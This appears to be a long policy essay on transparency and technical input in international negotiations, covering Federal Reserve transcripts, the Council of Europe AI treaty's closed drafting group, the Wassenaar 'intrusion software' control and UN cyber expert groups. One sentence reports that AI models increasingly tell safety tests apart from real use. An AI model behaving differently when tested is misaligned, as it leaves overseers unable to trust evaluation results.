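In *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, Fingleton and Raith modelled bargainers who want to look skilled. They found that the less skilled ones bargain more aggressively when their employers can watch.

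Negotiators who face an audience can also take their discussion elsewhere. *Negotiating with your mouth full*, which covers the Council of the European Union from 1990 to 2019, argues that opening formal meetings gives ministers a reason to move sensitive talks into informal breaks. If they do, the public sees little of substance in the formal meeting, and there are no minutes of the informal talks.

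### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The best natural experiment on publicity comes from central banking. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, has eight scheduled meetings a year and 19 participants at full strength, 12 of whom vote. Staff had long taped the meetings to help write the minutes, and most members believed staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, Chair Alan Greenspan disclosed that typed transcripts going back to 1976 still existed. The committee soon agreed to publish its transcripts with a delay of about five years.

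This happened to let researchers compare how members spoke when they thought nobody would ever read their exact words with how they spoke once they knew somebody would. The chair and the job stayed the same. Greenspan had previously told a congressional committee that members tried out new ideas freely and rejected many of them, which is the sort of talk a transcript might discourage.

*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) examines whether members voiced disagreement with Greenspan's proposals in meetings from 1989 to 1997. Spoken disagreement is a better measure than votes, because members often object and then vote with the chair. By Meade's count, they disagreed aloud roughly 30% of the time in the Greenspan years but formally dissented in only about 8% of votes. Members became less willing to voice dissent after 1993, as the candour argument predicts.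 But a simple before-and-after comparison can't completely rule out other explanations, such as economic changes that gave members less to disagree about.

In 2018 three other economists dealt with that problem by comparing newer members with veterans. Newcomers have a greater need to build a reputation, so publicity should affect them more, while a change in the economy should affect everyone. The economists ran text-analysis software on the transcripts of 149 meetings under Greenspan to identify each speaker's topics. After 1993, newcomers covered more topics and cited more figures when the committee reviewed the economy, apparently because they had prepared better, but they took less part in the back-and-forth when it debated interest rates.

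So publicity made newcomers both more diligent and more timid. To compare the two effects, the economists measured how far other members later took up the subjects a newcomer had raised. By this measure newcomers gained influence after 1993, which suggests that the better preparation outweighed the lost debate. This result counts against citing the Federal Reserve as proof that publicity ruins discussion. Still, an influence score based on topics doesn't measure whether the committee set better interest rates. Other economists have suggested that the real argument moved to conversations before the meeting, which the software can't analyze.

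Monetary policy meetings are only partly comparable to diplomatic ones. Committee members work for one institution and share a goal, so they mostly disagree about facts and judgement, whereas diplomats disagree about interests, follow instructions and have concessions to hide. Even when a meeting is closed, diplomats' own governments get a full report of what they say and can end their careers over it. The Federal Reserve also kept its meetings closed throughout and changed only how it handled the record.

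In AI governance, the closest match to the Federal Reserve's meetings is probably a meeting of testing institutes, where scientists compare evidence. Publishing a transcript after a few years might lead the scientists to prepare better and speak only slightly less frankly. The Federal Reserve results are a much weaker guide to talks between the United States and China.

### How the Council of Europe closed its drafting group

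The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. In 2022 its Committee on Artificial Intelligence began work on the first binding international treaty on AI. Civil-society groups and companies could attend meetings of the full committee as observers. The United States, Canada and Japan were not members of the Council and had no vote, but they could join the treaty later.

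At the committee's meeting in September 2022, the United States proposed that only potential parties to the treaty should draft it. This would include the United States but exclude anyone who wasn't a government or the EU. Canada and Britain spoke in support, according to the International Chamber of Commerce's report *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

Accounts differ on whether the committee approved the group. The official list of decisions (Council of Europe, 2022) records that the committee established it. The ICC reported that the committee never formally approved the idea and that the minutes presented it as approved. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* quoted a news report with the same complaint, in which anonymous sources added that the United States had pressured the secretariat, which wanted an American signature.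 According to that news report, the United States wanted to keep countries' positions from becoming public. Officials later gave Hoxtell (2025) two justifications, reported in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*: a smaller group would work faster, and states would speak more candidly, since their positions had been leaking.

The argument came into the open in Strasbourg in January 2023, when six organisations, including AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials and the Istanbul Bar Association, asked the committee to admit them to the drafting group or at least let them observe it. Four member states' delegations supported closer observation, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023). The ICC reported that Britain and the EU argued for keeping the decision and the other countries then agreed. Whatever had happened in September, governments now had a clear chance to let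 the organisations in and declined.

The chair, Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, offered a compromise. The full committee would meet before and after each drafting session. Observers could propose wording beforehand and would receive the new draft, with reasons for the changes, within days of the session. He also pointed out that outsiders had contributed to the preparatory work from 2019 to 2021.

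The excluded groups were not satisfied with the decision. Merve Hickok, Marc Rotenberg and Karine Caunes argued in Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023) that it conflicted with the committee's own terms of reference. They contrasted the Council of Europe's 2001 Cybercrime Convention, which governments drafted largely in private, with its modernised privacy convention, which civil society helped to shape. The comparison shows that the Council of Europe could have chosen openness. Their explanation of the earlier secrecy is weaker. They link it to the attacks of September 2001, but governments had finished most of the drafting by then.

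Later protests addressed the treaty's substance as well as the exclusion of civil society. Access Now's *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023) urged the drafters to build on the earlier committee's proposals. A joint letter in July, included in ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023), expressed deep regret at the exclusion. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American research group, objected in *The CoE Convention on AI, Human Rights, Democracy* that non-member states sat in the drafting sessions while civil society did not. The center's later statement blamed non-member states for the exclusion, which understates the Europeans' responsibility.

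In practice, outsiders could contribute less than Schneider's compromise was meant to allow. Hoxtell found that observers had little time to comment, and that restrictions on the drafts kept them from consulting their own members. Civil-society groups often repeated their written comments aloud in the full committee to make sure governments noticed them. The groups still won a requirement for states to assess the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

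Companies were outside the drafting group too, but this hurt them less. Their attendance at the full committee fell considerably after a draft appeared in July 2023, because they could see that the treaty would impose little on them directly. They could also lobby a government that was in the drafting group. In January 2024 a letter on the website of a software trade association, SIIA (2024), urged the US Secretary of State to keep binding standards for private industry out of the treaty.

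### The private-sector clause

The hardest dispute in the drafting group was whether the treaty should cover private companies. The EU wanted it to cover them by default and to let each state exempt them. The United States, supported by Britain, Canada and Japan, wanted to leave them out unless a state chose to include them. American negotiators said they could not sign otherwise, because Congress had not passed a law that could support wider obligations.

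The Americans got most of what they wanted. The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each state must address the risks, but it may either apply the treaty's obligations or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice, a condition the European Commission won. Ukraine chose other measures when it signed, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the treaty does not cover public and private actors equally, as CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reported.

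The timing suggests that closing the sessions did not produce this clause. Statewatch noted that the committee's first draft, which predated the closed sessions, already covered only AI systems operated by the public sector. The American position came from domestic law and politics, and an audience of campaigners would probably not have changed it. Observers might have made it more embarrassing for European governments to give way, which could have led to a stronger treaty without the United States, or to no treaty.

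The evidence that secrecy produced candour is also thin. Closing the meetings to observers did not reliably keep governments' positions private. In June 2023, months after the closure, Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023) described the American push to exclude companies from the treaty. The governments did trade concessions, as Stasavage's model would lead one to hope. The EU gave way on companies, and the United States dropped its demand that the treaty cover national-security uses of AI. But nobody can say whether they would have made the same trade if observers such as AlgorithmWatch had been present.

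The treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed that day. The European Parliament later approved it by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to Sud.ua, and the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the EU does not count towards those three. In mid-June 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* gave no date for its entry into force.

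European governments weakened the clause on companies and shut out their own civil-society groups to get the United States to sign. But that signature may never become binding. Hoxtell thought it highly unlikely that the United States would ratify under President Trump.

### Rules for partial secrecy

A forum can be partly closed by withholding the speakers' identities, some of the content, or everything for a limited time. Governments commonly use four rules, often together.

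| Rule | What it protects | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attribution: participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it | Officials who depart from their government's line | Which government blocked or weakened a proposal |
| Classified annex: the forum publishes its main text and restricts the sensitive details | Test results that would help an attacker | Whether the evidence supports the published conclusions |
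| Published agenda: outsiders learn the subjects but not the discussion | Outsiders' chance to send comments in time | Positions, and anything that members settle informally |
| Delayed minutes: the record appears weeks or years later | Offers that are still on the table | Mistakes, until it is too late to correct them |

Non-attribution is most useful for an exchange of ideas and does the most harm when a group is agreeing a text, because voters then cannot tell what their own government did. The Council of Europe's minutes, for example, do not name the "four delegations of member States" that favoured closer observation, but the ICC's report on the same meeting mentioned Slovenia and Austria as sympathetic to the outsiders. The rule hid a good deal from citizens at home that the organisations in the room could see for themselves.

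A classified annex suits AI testing better than most diplomatic subjects. A network of institutes could publish its finding that a model gives real help with biological weapons and keep the prompts that produced that help in the annex. It should also let a few independent experts with security clearance check the public summary against the annex. Without this check, a government could exaggerate a danger or hide one. Restricting ordinary drafts is harder to justify, because publishing a draft treaty clause doesn't help anyone build a weapon.

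Governments can publish an agenda with almost no effort, but outsiders need it early. The Council of Europe's *Agenda* (2023) for the January meeting is dated 10 January, the day before the meeting began, which left civil-society groups no time to consult their members or write a useful comment.

The length of a delay in publishing records matters more than the principle of delaying them. The Federal Reserve publishes minutes without most names after three weeks and full transcripts after about five years, so investors soon learn that members disagreed, and historians can later identify them. The Council of Europe's report on its September 2022 meeting, where the disputed decision may have been taken, is dated 13 January 2023. That was 112 days after the meeting ended and the last day of the next meeting, at which governments decided to keep the drafting group closed.

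## How technical knowledge reaches a group that industry cannot join

A government-only drafting group excludes most of the people who know the technology. This is a bigger problem than usual with advanced AI, because much of the evidence has never left the companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists things that developers know but often don't disclose, such as their training data, the safety problems that arose during development, and the results of internal tests. Leading companies also have internal systems that are more capable than the ones they sell. Few incident reports reach outsiders, so it is hard to judge how well the companies' safeguards work. Independent researchers can't make up for the missing information by building a comparable model, because that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

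If developers took part, they would know far more than the diplomats but might still not know whether their models were safe. They often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. Their own test results have also become less reliable because models are now better at distinguishing a safety test from real use.

### Six ways in

A government can put specialists on its own delegation. They hear the argument as it happens and can object to a clause while it is still a draft. The head of the delegation decides who comes and when they speak. Countries with no specialists get nothing from this route, and even a rich country can send someone from the wrong branch of the field. (A few governments can now send scientists from public institutes that have tested the models themselves.)

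Written submissions are cheaper and can be very detailed. Before its 2026 session, the UN Global Dialogue opened an online portal for them, which Global Partners Digital recommends to organisations that cannot attend in person. Officials decide which submissions to read and what to pass on. But people often have to write without having seen a draft, so they answer the question officials thought to ask. Companies with policy departments can also send far more than a lone researcher.

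Diplomats can at least ask questions in an invited briefing. In February 2026, ambassadors spent two hours in New York with experts, company representatives and civil-society groups. The United Nations Foundation's summary, *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), notes that governments still lack shared definitions of harm, safety thresholds and evaluation methods. Ambassadors should know that, but they need far more detail to draft a clause. The organiser also chooses the speakers, and a non-specialist audience may not notice when a confident speaker is wrong.

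A standing advisory body reviews proposals year after year, so its members learn how officials think and may see texts that the public doesn't. The agency that runs the body controls its membership and papers. Such a body works well for familiar subjects but badly for new ones, because it may have no members who are experts in them.

A separate scientific panel reviews the research and publishes its conclusions. Its members decide which findings to include, which makes the result harder for any one government to distort. But panels are slow and depend heavily on published work. Participants at the New York meeting also worried that a panel might claim too little, leaving governments too uncertain to act, or claim too much and give them false certainty.

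People can say things in track 2 talks that nobody will say officially, but their claims can be hard to check. A June 2026 meeting at the British High Commission in Ottawa, though not quite track 2, shows the difficulty. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reported that one speaker had recently visited California and found people at leading AI companies "very concerned" about the speed of development and wanting middle powers to step in. The meeting's rules kept the speaker anonymous, and the speaker was repeating what other unnamed people had said. An official who heard this could not check how many employees felt that way or how much they knew.

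### The Wassenaar Arrangement and "intrusion software"

Governments used several of these routes in a case that went badly wrong. Companies have no seat in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group founded in 1996 that had 41 member states at the time. Its members agree on lists of weapons and "dual-use" goods (civilian products with military uses) that a company needs a government licence to sell abroad. They change the lists by consensus each December, and each government then writes the changes into its own rules.

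During the Arab Spring uprisings, which began in late 2010, it emerged that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with Western software. Privacy International and other campaigners pressed Britain to restrict the trade, and Britain and France then negotiated new controls (Hinck 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*). Kevin Wolf, the US official in charge of export rules, said the intended targets included the spyware of Hacking Team in Italy and Gamma in Germany, and the products of Vupen in France (Wolf 2016, *Statement of Kevin J. Wolf*).

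In December 2013 the members added the controls to their list. They defined intrusion software as software that is designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to "defeat 'protective countermeasures'", and that extracts or changes data or makes a program run instructions from an outside source. They controlled the products that generate, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, but not the software itself, because anyone with an infected computer might export it by forwarding an email. They also controlled what the Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), calls "technology required for the development of intrusion software".

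The technology entry caused most of the harm. Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in a German company's software. To prove it is serious, she writes a short program that gets past the software's protections and makes it follow her instructions. Her program fits the definition of intrusion software, although she wrote it to get the flaw fixed. Her unpublished notes on how it works are technology for developing such software. Emailing them to Germany counts as an export, so she would need a licence first, and criminals might be using the same flaw while she waited.

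Officials who helped draft the controls said they never meant to cover legitimate research tools, according to Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*. Negotiators told Just Security much the same. But exporters have to comply with the text, whatever the negotiators intended. In October 2014, *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software...*, by Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, warned of extensive harm to research and defensive software and proposed different wording.

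Seven months later, on 20 May 2015, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft rule that would have required a licence to send the controlled items anywhere except Canada. The bureau would normally have issued a final rule straight away, but its staff had begun to suspect that the controls were much broader than they had understood. They therefore asked for public comment, including on whether the rule would harm legitimate research into vulnerabilities.

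More than 260 comments arrived, and Wolf described virtually all of them as negative. Some commenters said the definition covered tools for recovering infected machines and installing security patches. Others pointed out that security companies test their clients' networks by attacking them, with permission, so their tools necessarily resemble an attacker's. Researchers worried about collaborating across borders. Many people who find flaws are self-taught and don't work for a security company. A software maker may never have heard of them until they report a flaw, so it can hardly get a licence in advance to discuss the flaw with them.

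The American draft was partly at fault. The digital-rights group EFF (2015) noted that Britain had implemented the same agreement without affecting vulnerability reporting, while the American draft could be read to cover it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Wassenaar* (2017) is the transcript of a hearing that two House subcommittees held in January 2016. Officials testified that 31 of the 41 members had already implemented the control, apparently without controversy. Iain Mulholland, an engineer at the software company VMware, replied that most of those countries had no vibrant technology industry to harm. He may have been right, but a narrow reading of the rules, like Britain's, would also explain the lack of controversy. The control was also doing little to restrict at least one of its targets, Hacking Team's software. Microsoft's witness said that Italy had licensed the software under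 the control, and that leaked emails showed sales to Ethiopia and Sudan.

Nextgov's *Wassenaar Arrangement could get a redo over cyber* (2016) quoted Ann Ganzer, the head of the American delegation, as saying that with the information she now had, "clearly we would have negotiated differently".

### The repair

In March 2016 the Commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, told industry that the United States would not implement the control. According to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Cyber surveillance export control reform in the United States*, she also promised to try to have it deleted entirely. The other members did not agree to delete it, and that December they also rejected narrower wording.

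In December 2017 the Wassenaar states accepted three main changes. For products that run intrusion software, "command and control" replaced the broader language about operating or communicating with it. A new note excluded ordinary software updates that the system's owner has authorised. Most important for researchers, the technology entries now "do not apply to 'vulnerability disclosure' or 'cyber incident response'", as quoted in The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017). A researcher in Boston could now send her notes on a vulnerability to a German company without a licence. Hinck thought that the basic definition might still cover some legitimate tools used for other purposes.

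The United States took nearly four more years to write its own version. The interim rule, in the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), adopted the amended text and added an exception that lets companies send cyber-security products to most destinations without applying for a licence. The exception is narrower for many foreign governments, and it does not cover an exporter who has reason to know that the buyer will break into systems without permission. This test is better than the 2013 one because defenders and attackers write similar code but use it differently. The rule took effect in March 2022. KPMG's *U.S. final rule, information security controls of cybersecurity items* (2022) reported the final version that May, more than eight years after the members agreed the original wording.

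### Would a seat have prevented the mistake?

The Americans did consult industry early, so the lesson is not simply that governments should have done so. The Commerce Department has six technical advisory committees of volunteers from industry. Wolf told the House of Representatives hearing that officials had shown the original idea to the relevant committees before agreeing to it, and that nobody had objected.

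Cheri McGuire of Symantec, a security software company, offered two explanations. As far as she knew, no cyber-security company sat on the committees, and she understood that the wording the committees saw was not what the Wassenaar members finally adopted. Wolf put more weight on interpretation, saying that others had read "exactly the same words" and reasonably concluded that they covered much more. These explanations can all be true, since the committees may have seen an early version and may also have lacked people who would have spotted the trouble in the final one.

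A security researcher with a seat would have seen the wording change and could have objected immediately. But industry seats would not necessarily have gone to researchers. Hacking Team was also part of the industry, and under the consensus rule a seat would have let it veto a control on its own products. A large software company would have been a more likely choice, though it could have spoken only indirectly for the self-taught people who find many of the flaws.

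Consulting the right readers on the final text would probably have been enough. Bratus and colleagues identified the problem from outside the negotiations once the text was public. The later talks also suggest that consultation can be enough. From June 2016, Mulholland and another security specialist, Katie Moussouris, took part in the technical meetings and helped to clarify the language, as Moussouris described in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*. Neither represented a US government department or needed a veto to get the exemptions written.

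Their first attempt still failed, which shows how much timing matters. Before December 2013 the United States could have blocked the wording alone. Afterwards it needed 40 other governments to agree to change it, and most of them had already updated their own rules and saw no problem. A forum that decides by consensus therefore has good reason to pause between settling a text and adopting it, and to ask a few practitioners to try the wording on their ordinary work.

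Governments could make the same mistake with AI. Outside testers look for weaknesses in a model by trying to get around its safeguards, a practice known as red-teaming. An export control on "tools for defeating AI safeguards" would sound sensible to most diplomats, but it could stop a tester in one country from warning a developer in another.

### What export-control clubs do well

The spread of the flawed control also shows how effective these groups can be. About three-quarters of the members put the new entry into their national rules within roughly two years, though no treaty obliged them to. Hinck notes that the European Union added it to its own list in 2015, and that Israel, which isn't a member, has a law that automatically adopts all Wassenaar controls. Governments go along partly because a common list protects their own exporters, whose competitors in other member states must also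 apply for licences.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a similar club that governments formed after India's nuclear test of 1974, has had a documented effect on American law. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it regularly requires a licence, on nuclear non-proliferation grounds, for items on the group's dual-use list. In the 2015 draft it proposed deleting a reference to nuclear controls from one software entry because the group did not list that software. This shows that a club without treaty powers can shape national law in some detail. It is much harder to tell whether the licences have kept any country from building a bomb.

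Control lists work best for things that officials can count. Mulholland, a former soldier, told Congress about Russian inspectors who came to his base with a list of 36 missile launchers, found 36, and were satisfied. He then held up the code for Heartbleed, a notorious security flaw, which was 40 lines long and could have been photocopied by anyone. A control list is likely to work better for advanced AI chips, which are physical goods that pass through customs, than for a model's weights, which are a file that a thief can copy.

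A club's membership also limits what it can do. Brazil, China and India were outside Wassenaar at the time of the hearing, though India joined in December 2017. A list of dangerous AI technologies that did not bind China would leave out one of the two countries that matter most.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments have relied mainly on separate scientific panels to inform their talks on AI. The older of the two main panels produces the *International AI Safety Report*, which the governments at Bletchley Park requested in 2023. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the panel. It published an interim report in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

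Governments take part in the International AI Safety Report through an advisory panel. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, lists one member nominated by each of 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU. Nominees could be officials or academics; Canada named its chief science adviser and Brazil a university professor, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report: expert advisory panel members*. The nominating countries in the 2026 edition include China but not the United States, although most of the leading developers are American.

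The nominees gave only technical feedback. More than 30 writers had full discretion over the text and incorporated comments where they thought it appropriate, so a government could persuade them but not overrule them. Britain also provides part of the secretariat through its AI Security Institute. In the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. That makes it awkward for them to disown the findings later, but it also lets them weaken sentences they dislike.

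Companies comment on the same terms as other outsiders. The 18 industry reviewers in 2026 included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. About 30 organisations took part as civil society reviewers, including NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software industry. Company reviewers can correct misunderstandings about how models work, but the review process does not require them to hand over unpublished test results.

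The 2026 edition is narrower than its predecessor and concentrates on risks that arise with the most capable systems. It reports that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Several added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but some of their findings bear directly on what governments might write. For example, developers can now improve a model's abilities by giving it more computing power when it answers, not only when they train it, which weakens the case for thresholds based on training computation.

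A yearly report also goes out of date quickly. The February edition said that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. At that pace, a diplomat who relied on the report in December could badly underestimate what agents can do.

### The UN scientific panel

The newer body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025, in the same resolution as the Global Dialogue. The Secretary-General recommended 40 experts, and the Assembly appointed them in 2026, this time without consensus. New Kerala's *UN Launches Global AI Panel with 40 Experts to Guide Governance* reported that the United States had asked for a recorded vote.

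The panel's members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government, company or institution, according to the United Nations. Nearly half are from developing regions. Many countries have no leading AI developer and few specialists to put on a delegation. The panel gives them advice from experts they helped to appoint, though it alone is responsible for what it publishes. Its mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it, and to set out where scientists disagree as well as where they agree.

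In July 2026 the members presented their first findings at the Global Dialogue in Geneva. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) covers seven areas. The panel plans to update it during the year and add briefs on particular subjects, so it might not go out of date as quickly as the Safety Report. IISD (2026), a research institute that follows UN negotiations, highlighted the report's warning that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The warning is important, but Bengio and colleagues had described much the same problem in February. The UN panel's main contribution so far is that it addresses all 193 member states, including those with no nominee on the Safety Report's panel.

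Neither panel of scientists would have caught the Wassenaar error, because neither has the job of checking draft clauses. The negotiators wrote a sentence that covered the wrong people, which was more a drafting mistake than a misunderstanding of computer security. Whichever forum turns the panels' findings into an agreement will need specialists to read the draft before it is final.

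## How governments agree a text by consensus: UN expert groups on cyber security and autonomous weapons

UN security talks usually run by consensus, so one government can block a sentence that all the others want, even after specialists have explained what it would do in practice. Six UN expert groups on cyber security worked under this rule between 2004 and 2021. Two ended without a report, and the other four wrote most of the rules that governments now cite when they accuse each other of hacking.

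These groups are probably the closest precedent for a small government-only forum on AI. They also dealt with a fast-changing technology that private companies mostly build and that armed forces want to use. *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (Rice and Lindsey Curtet, 2025) proposed cyber diplomacy as a model for governing harmful uses of AI, although it listed slowness and weak enforcement among the problems with cyber diplomacy.

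### How an expert group produces a report

The process starts with a General Assembly resolution that sets the subject and a deadline. For the 2014–15 group, the Assembly requested a study of threats, norms of state behaviour and international law "with a view to promoting common understandings", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field of Information* (2015). The Secretary-General appointed experts from 20 states across the world's regions.

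*Group of Governmental Experts*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes the experts of 2019–21 as working in a personal capacity. This is mostly a formality, because nearly all the members of these groups were government officials, and few of them would have agreed to anything important without asking their capitals. Some also stayed for many years, including Andrey Krutskikh of Russia and Michele Markoff of the United States, who both sat in the first group in 2004 and were still there when the fifth collapsed in 2017.

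The experts of 2014–15 met for four separate weeks over about a year, in New York and Geneva. They exchanged views, then worked on a draft report. Experts from France, Kenya, Pakistan, Spain and Britain led the discussions. In this kind of negotiation, the group goes through the draft line by line, and any expert may ask for a change. The chair puts disputed words in brackets, talks privately to whoever objects and returns with a new version.

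On the last day the chair asks whether anyone objects to the text as a whole. If nobody does, the group has adopted it. An expert who dislikes a clause can therefore let it through without voting for it. The Secretary-General then passes the report to the General Assembly. In 2015 the Assembly's 193 member governments called on all member states to be guided by the group's report, a voluntary text agreed by 20 experts.

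If someone does object, almost none of the group's work is published. The United Nations (2017) reported the failure of the 2016–17 group in five pages, most of which list the members. The group had also discussed drafts on threats, confidence-building and help for countries with weak cyber defences, but the report includes none of that text. The Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog's *Turning down the heat on cyber norms?* pointed out that the format allows only a consensus report or no report, so outsiders never learn how much a failed group agreed on.

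### What the six groups produced

| Group | States | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–05 | 15 | No report |
| 2009–10 | 15 | A short plan for further work |
| 2012–13 | 15 | International law applies to cyberspace |
| 2014–15 | 20 | Eleven voluntary norms |
| 2016–17 | 25 | No report |
| 2019–21 | 25 | Guidance on carrying out the norms, and more on international law |

Each successful group started from what the previous one had agreed. In 2010 the experts agreed on little more than a list of subjects to work on, according to *UN Norms*, an article by the British defence institute RUSI. The list included help for poorer countries because the South African expert insisted on it.

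Three years later the experts agreed that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies to what states do in cyberspace. This meant that no government in the group could go on treating cyberspace as a place without law. The experts did not settle how particular rules apply, which turned out to be the harder question.

The 2014–15 group wrote the eleven norms. Under them, a state should not knowingly let others use its territory for internationally wrongful cyber operations. It should not attack another country's emergency response teams, the specialists who deal with serious hacking incidents, or use its own teams to attack anyone. Other norms cover things a state should do, such as helping a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack and encouraging people to report software flaws responsibly.

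The most important norm concerns critical infrastructure, such as power grids, and its wording shows how consensus works. A state should not use cyber activity "contrary to its obligations under international law" to intentionally damage another state's critical infrastructure. A government that claims its attack was lawful can therefore claim to have respected the norm. The experts added that the norms do not prohibit anything that international law otherwise allows.

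In 2021 the sixth group explained what each of the eleven existing norms might require, but added no new ones. Under the norm on reporting flaws, for example, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour in Cyberspace* (2021) suggests legal protection for security researchers and for people who test networks by attacking them. The Wassenaar states had accidentally threatened these same people with export controls in 2013.

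### Why two groups failed

The United Nations (2005) reported that the first attempt to agree on a text had failed, and its only explanation was "the complexity of the issues involved". RUSI's article attributes the failure to American opposition. Russia had proposed the group, according to HCSS (2021), a Dutch research institute, and Krutskikh chaired it. One dispute was over whether the talks should cover information itself as well as the networks that carry it. Western governments feared that a text about dangerous information would become an excuse for censorship.

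The failure of 2017 is better documented. It came down to one paragraph, number 34 in the draft, according to ESIL's *The Codification of the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations*. The paragraph named three parts of international law that the 2015 report had left vague or left out:

- countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that a state may use to make another state stop breaking the law;
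- self-defence, the right under Article 51 of the UN Charter to answer an armed attack with force;
- international humanitarian law, the rules that limit how armies fight.

Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017) named Cuba among the states that rejected the paragraph and said Russia and China reportedly did too. The Cuban expert, Miguel Rodríguez, told the final meeting that recognising self-defence in cyberspace would "legitimise … unilateral punitive force actions" by states that claimed to be victims of hacking, as quoted in BIIA's *UN cyber warfare talks collapse*. This is a reasonable worry for a small country, since victims often can't prove who attacked them and a powerful victim may retaliate without proof.

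The American expert, Markoff (2017), by contrast, suggested in *Explanation of Position at the Conclusion of the 2016-2017 UN Group* that governments which would not affirm these rules wanted to be free to act in cyberspace without limits.

The United States could have had a report in 2017 by accepting vaguer language, though most Western accounts blame the states that objected. It wanted explicit detail on self-defence and countermeasures, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Year in Review*. The experts of 2015 had referred to self-defence without using the word, by noting the "inherent right of States to take measures consistent with international law". In 2017 each side preferred having no report to accepting the level of detail the other wanted. The chair kept the group open after its last session and circulated a revised text in July, The Cipher Brief reported, but the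 group still did not agree.

EUISS, the European Union's security research institute, instead blamed the group's growing membership, along with its format and timing. This explanation has some support, because Cuba had no seat in the 2014–15 and 2019–21 groups, which both succeeded. But Russia and China sat in all of these groups. If they also opposed the paragraph, a smaller group without Cuba would have failed too.

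The 2019–21 group, which again had 25 members, got past the problem mostly by saying less. On self-defence, the experts repeated the roundabout phrase from 2015 and asked for further study. They did name international humanitarian law, but said that it applies only in armed conflict and that recalling its principles "by no means legitimizes or encourages conflict". That wording reads almost like a reply to Rodríguez. Their chapter on international law does not mention countermeasures.

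The General Assembly had also asked for a separate compendium in which each participating government could explain how it thought international law applied to cyber operations. Governments did not have to agree with each other's entries, so one could state clearly there that it could defend itself against a cyber attack, without holding up the report. An AI forum could use a similar compendium for questions such as when a model is too dangerous to release.

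### The arithmetic of a veto

If each member independently has a 98% chance of accepting a clause, the chance that all n members accept it is 0.98ⁿ. That is 0.74 for 15 members, 0.60 for 25, and 0.02 for the 193 member states of the UN. For 193 states to have the same chance of agreeing as 15, each would need about a 99.8% chance of accepting the clause.

If 20 members each had to accept all eleven norms in a report, with the same 98% chance of accepting each one, they would agree on the whole report about once in 85 attempts. But the 2014–15 group agreed on its report at the first attempt, and groups open to all 193 states have since adopted several reports, so the model's estimate is clearly too low.

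Most importantly, the chair revises clauses in response to objections. If Brazil objects to a word, for example, the chair finds another. Governments also follow their allies or regional groups, and many have no strong view on most clauses, so 193 states may hold only a dozen or so independent opinions. Members also accept clauses they dislike in return for ones they want.

The model overestimates the chance of agreement when an objection can't be traded away. If a major power will never accept a clause, a group that includes that power can't reach agreement, whatever the group's size. Every cyber group included the five permanent members of the Security Council. Going from 15 to 25 members added less risk of failure than the formula suggests, because the states most able and willing to hold out were already members.

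The usual drawback of the veto is weaker wording, which can't be seen by counting how many groups agreed a report. The groups of 2015 and 2021 each agreed one and the group of 2017 did not, but the 2017 draft stated the law more clearly than either of the agreed reports.

### The move to open-ended groups

After 2017 governments could not agree even on what kind of group should come next. In late 2018 the General Assembly approved two groups with nearly the same mandate. The United States sponsored another closed group of 25 experts, and Russia sponsored an open-ended working group that met in public.

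Russia argued that its group was fairer because it was open to everyone. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2021), Russia, like China, also hoped to reopen the existing norms and replace them with binding commitments closer to its own interests. But in March 2021 the open group adopted a report that endorsed the existing norms, and the closed group finished its own report two months later.

The open and closed groups both succeeded, but the open group had the easier job because it mainly had to accept norms that a closed group of 20 had already written. It did widen ownership, since a government in Africa or the Pacific that had never had an expert in the small groups could now say it had agreed to the norms itself.

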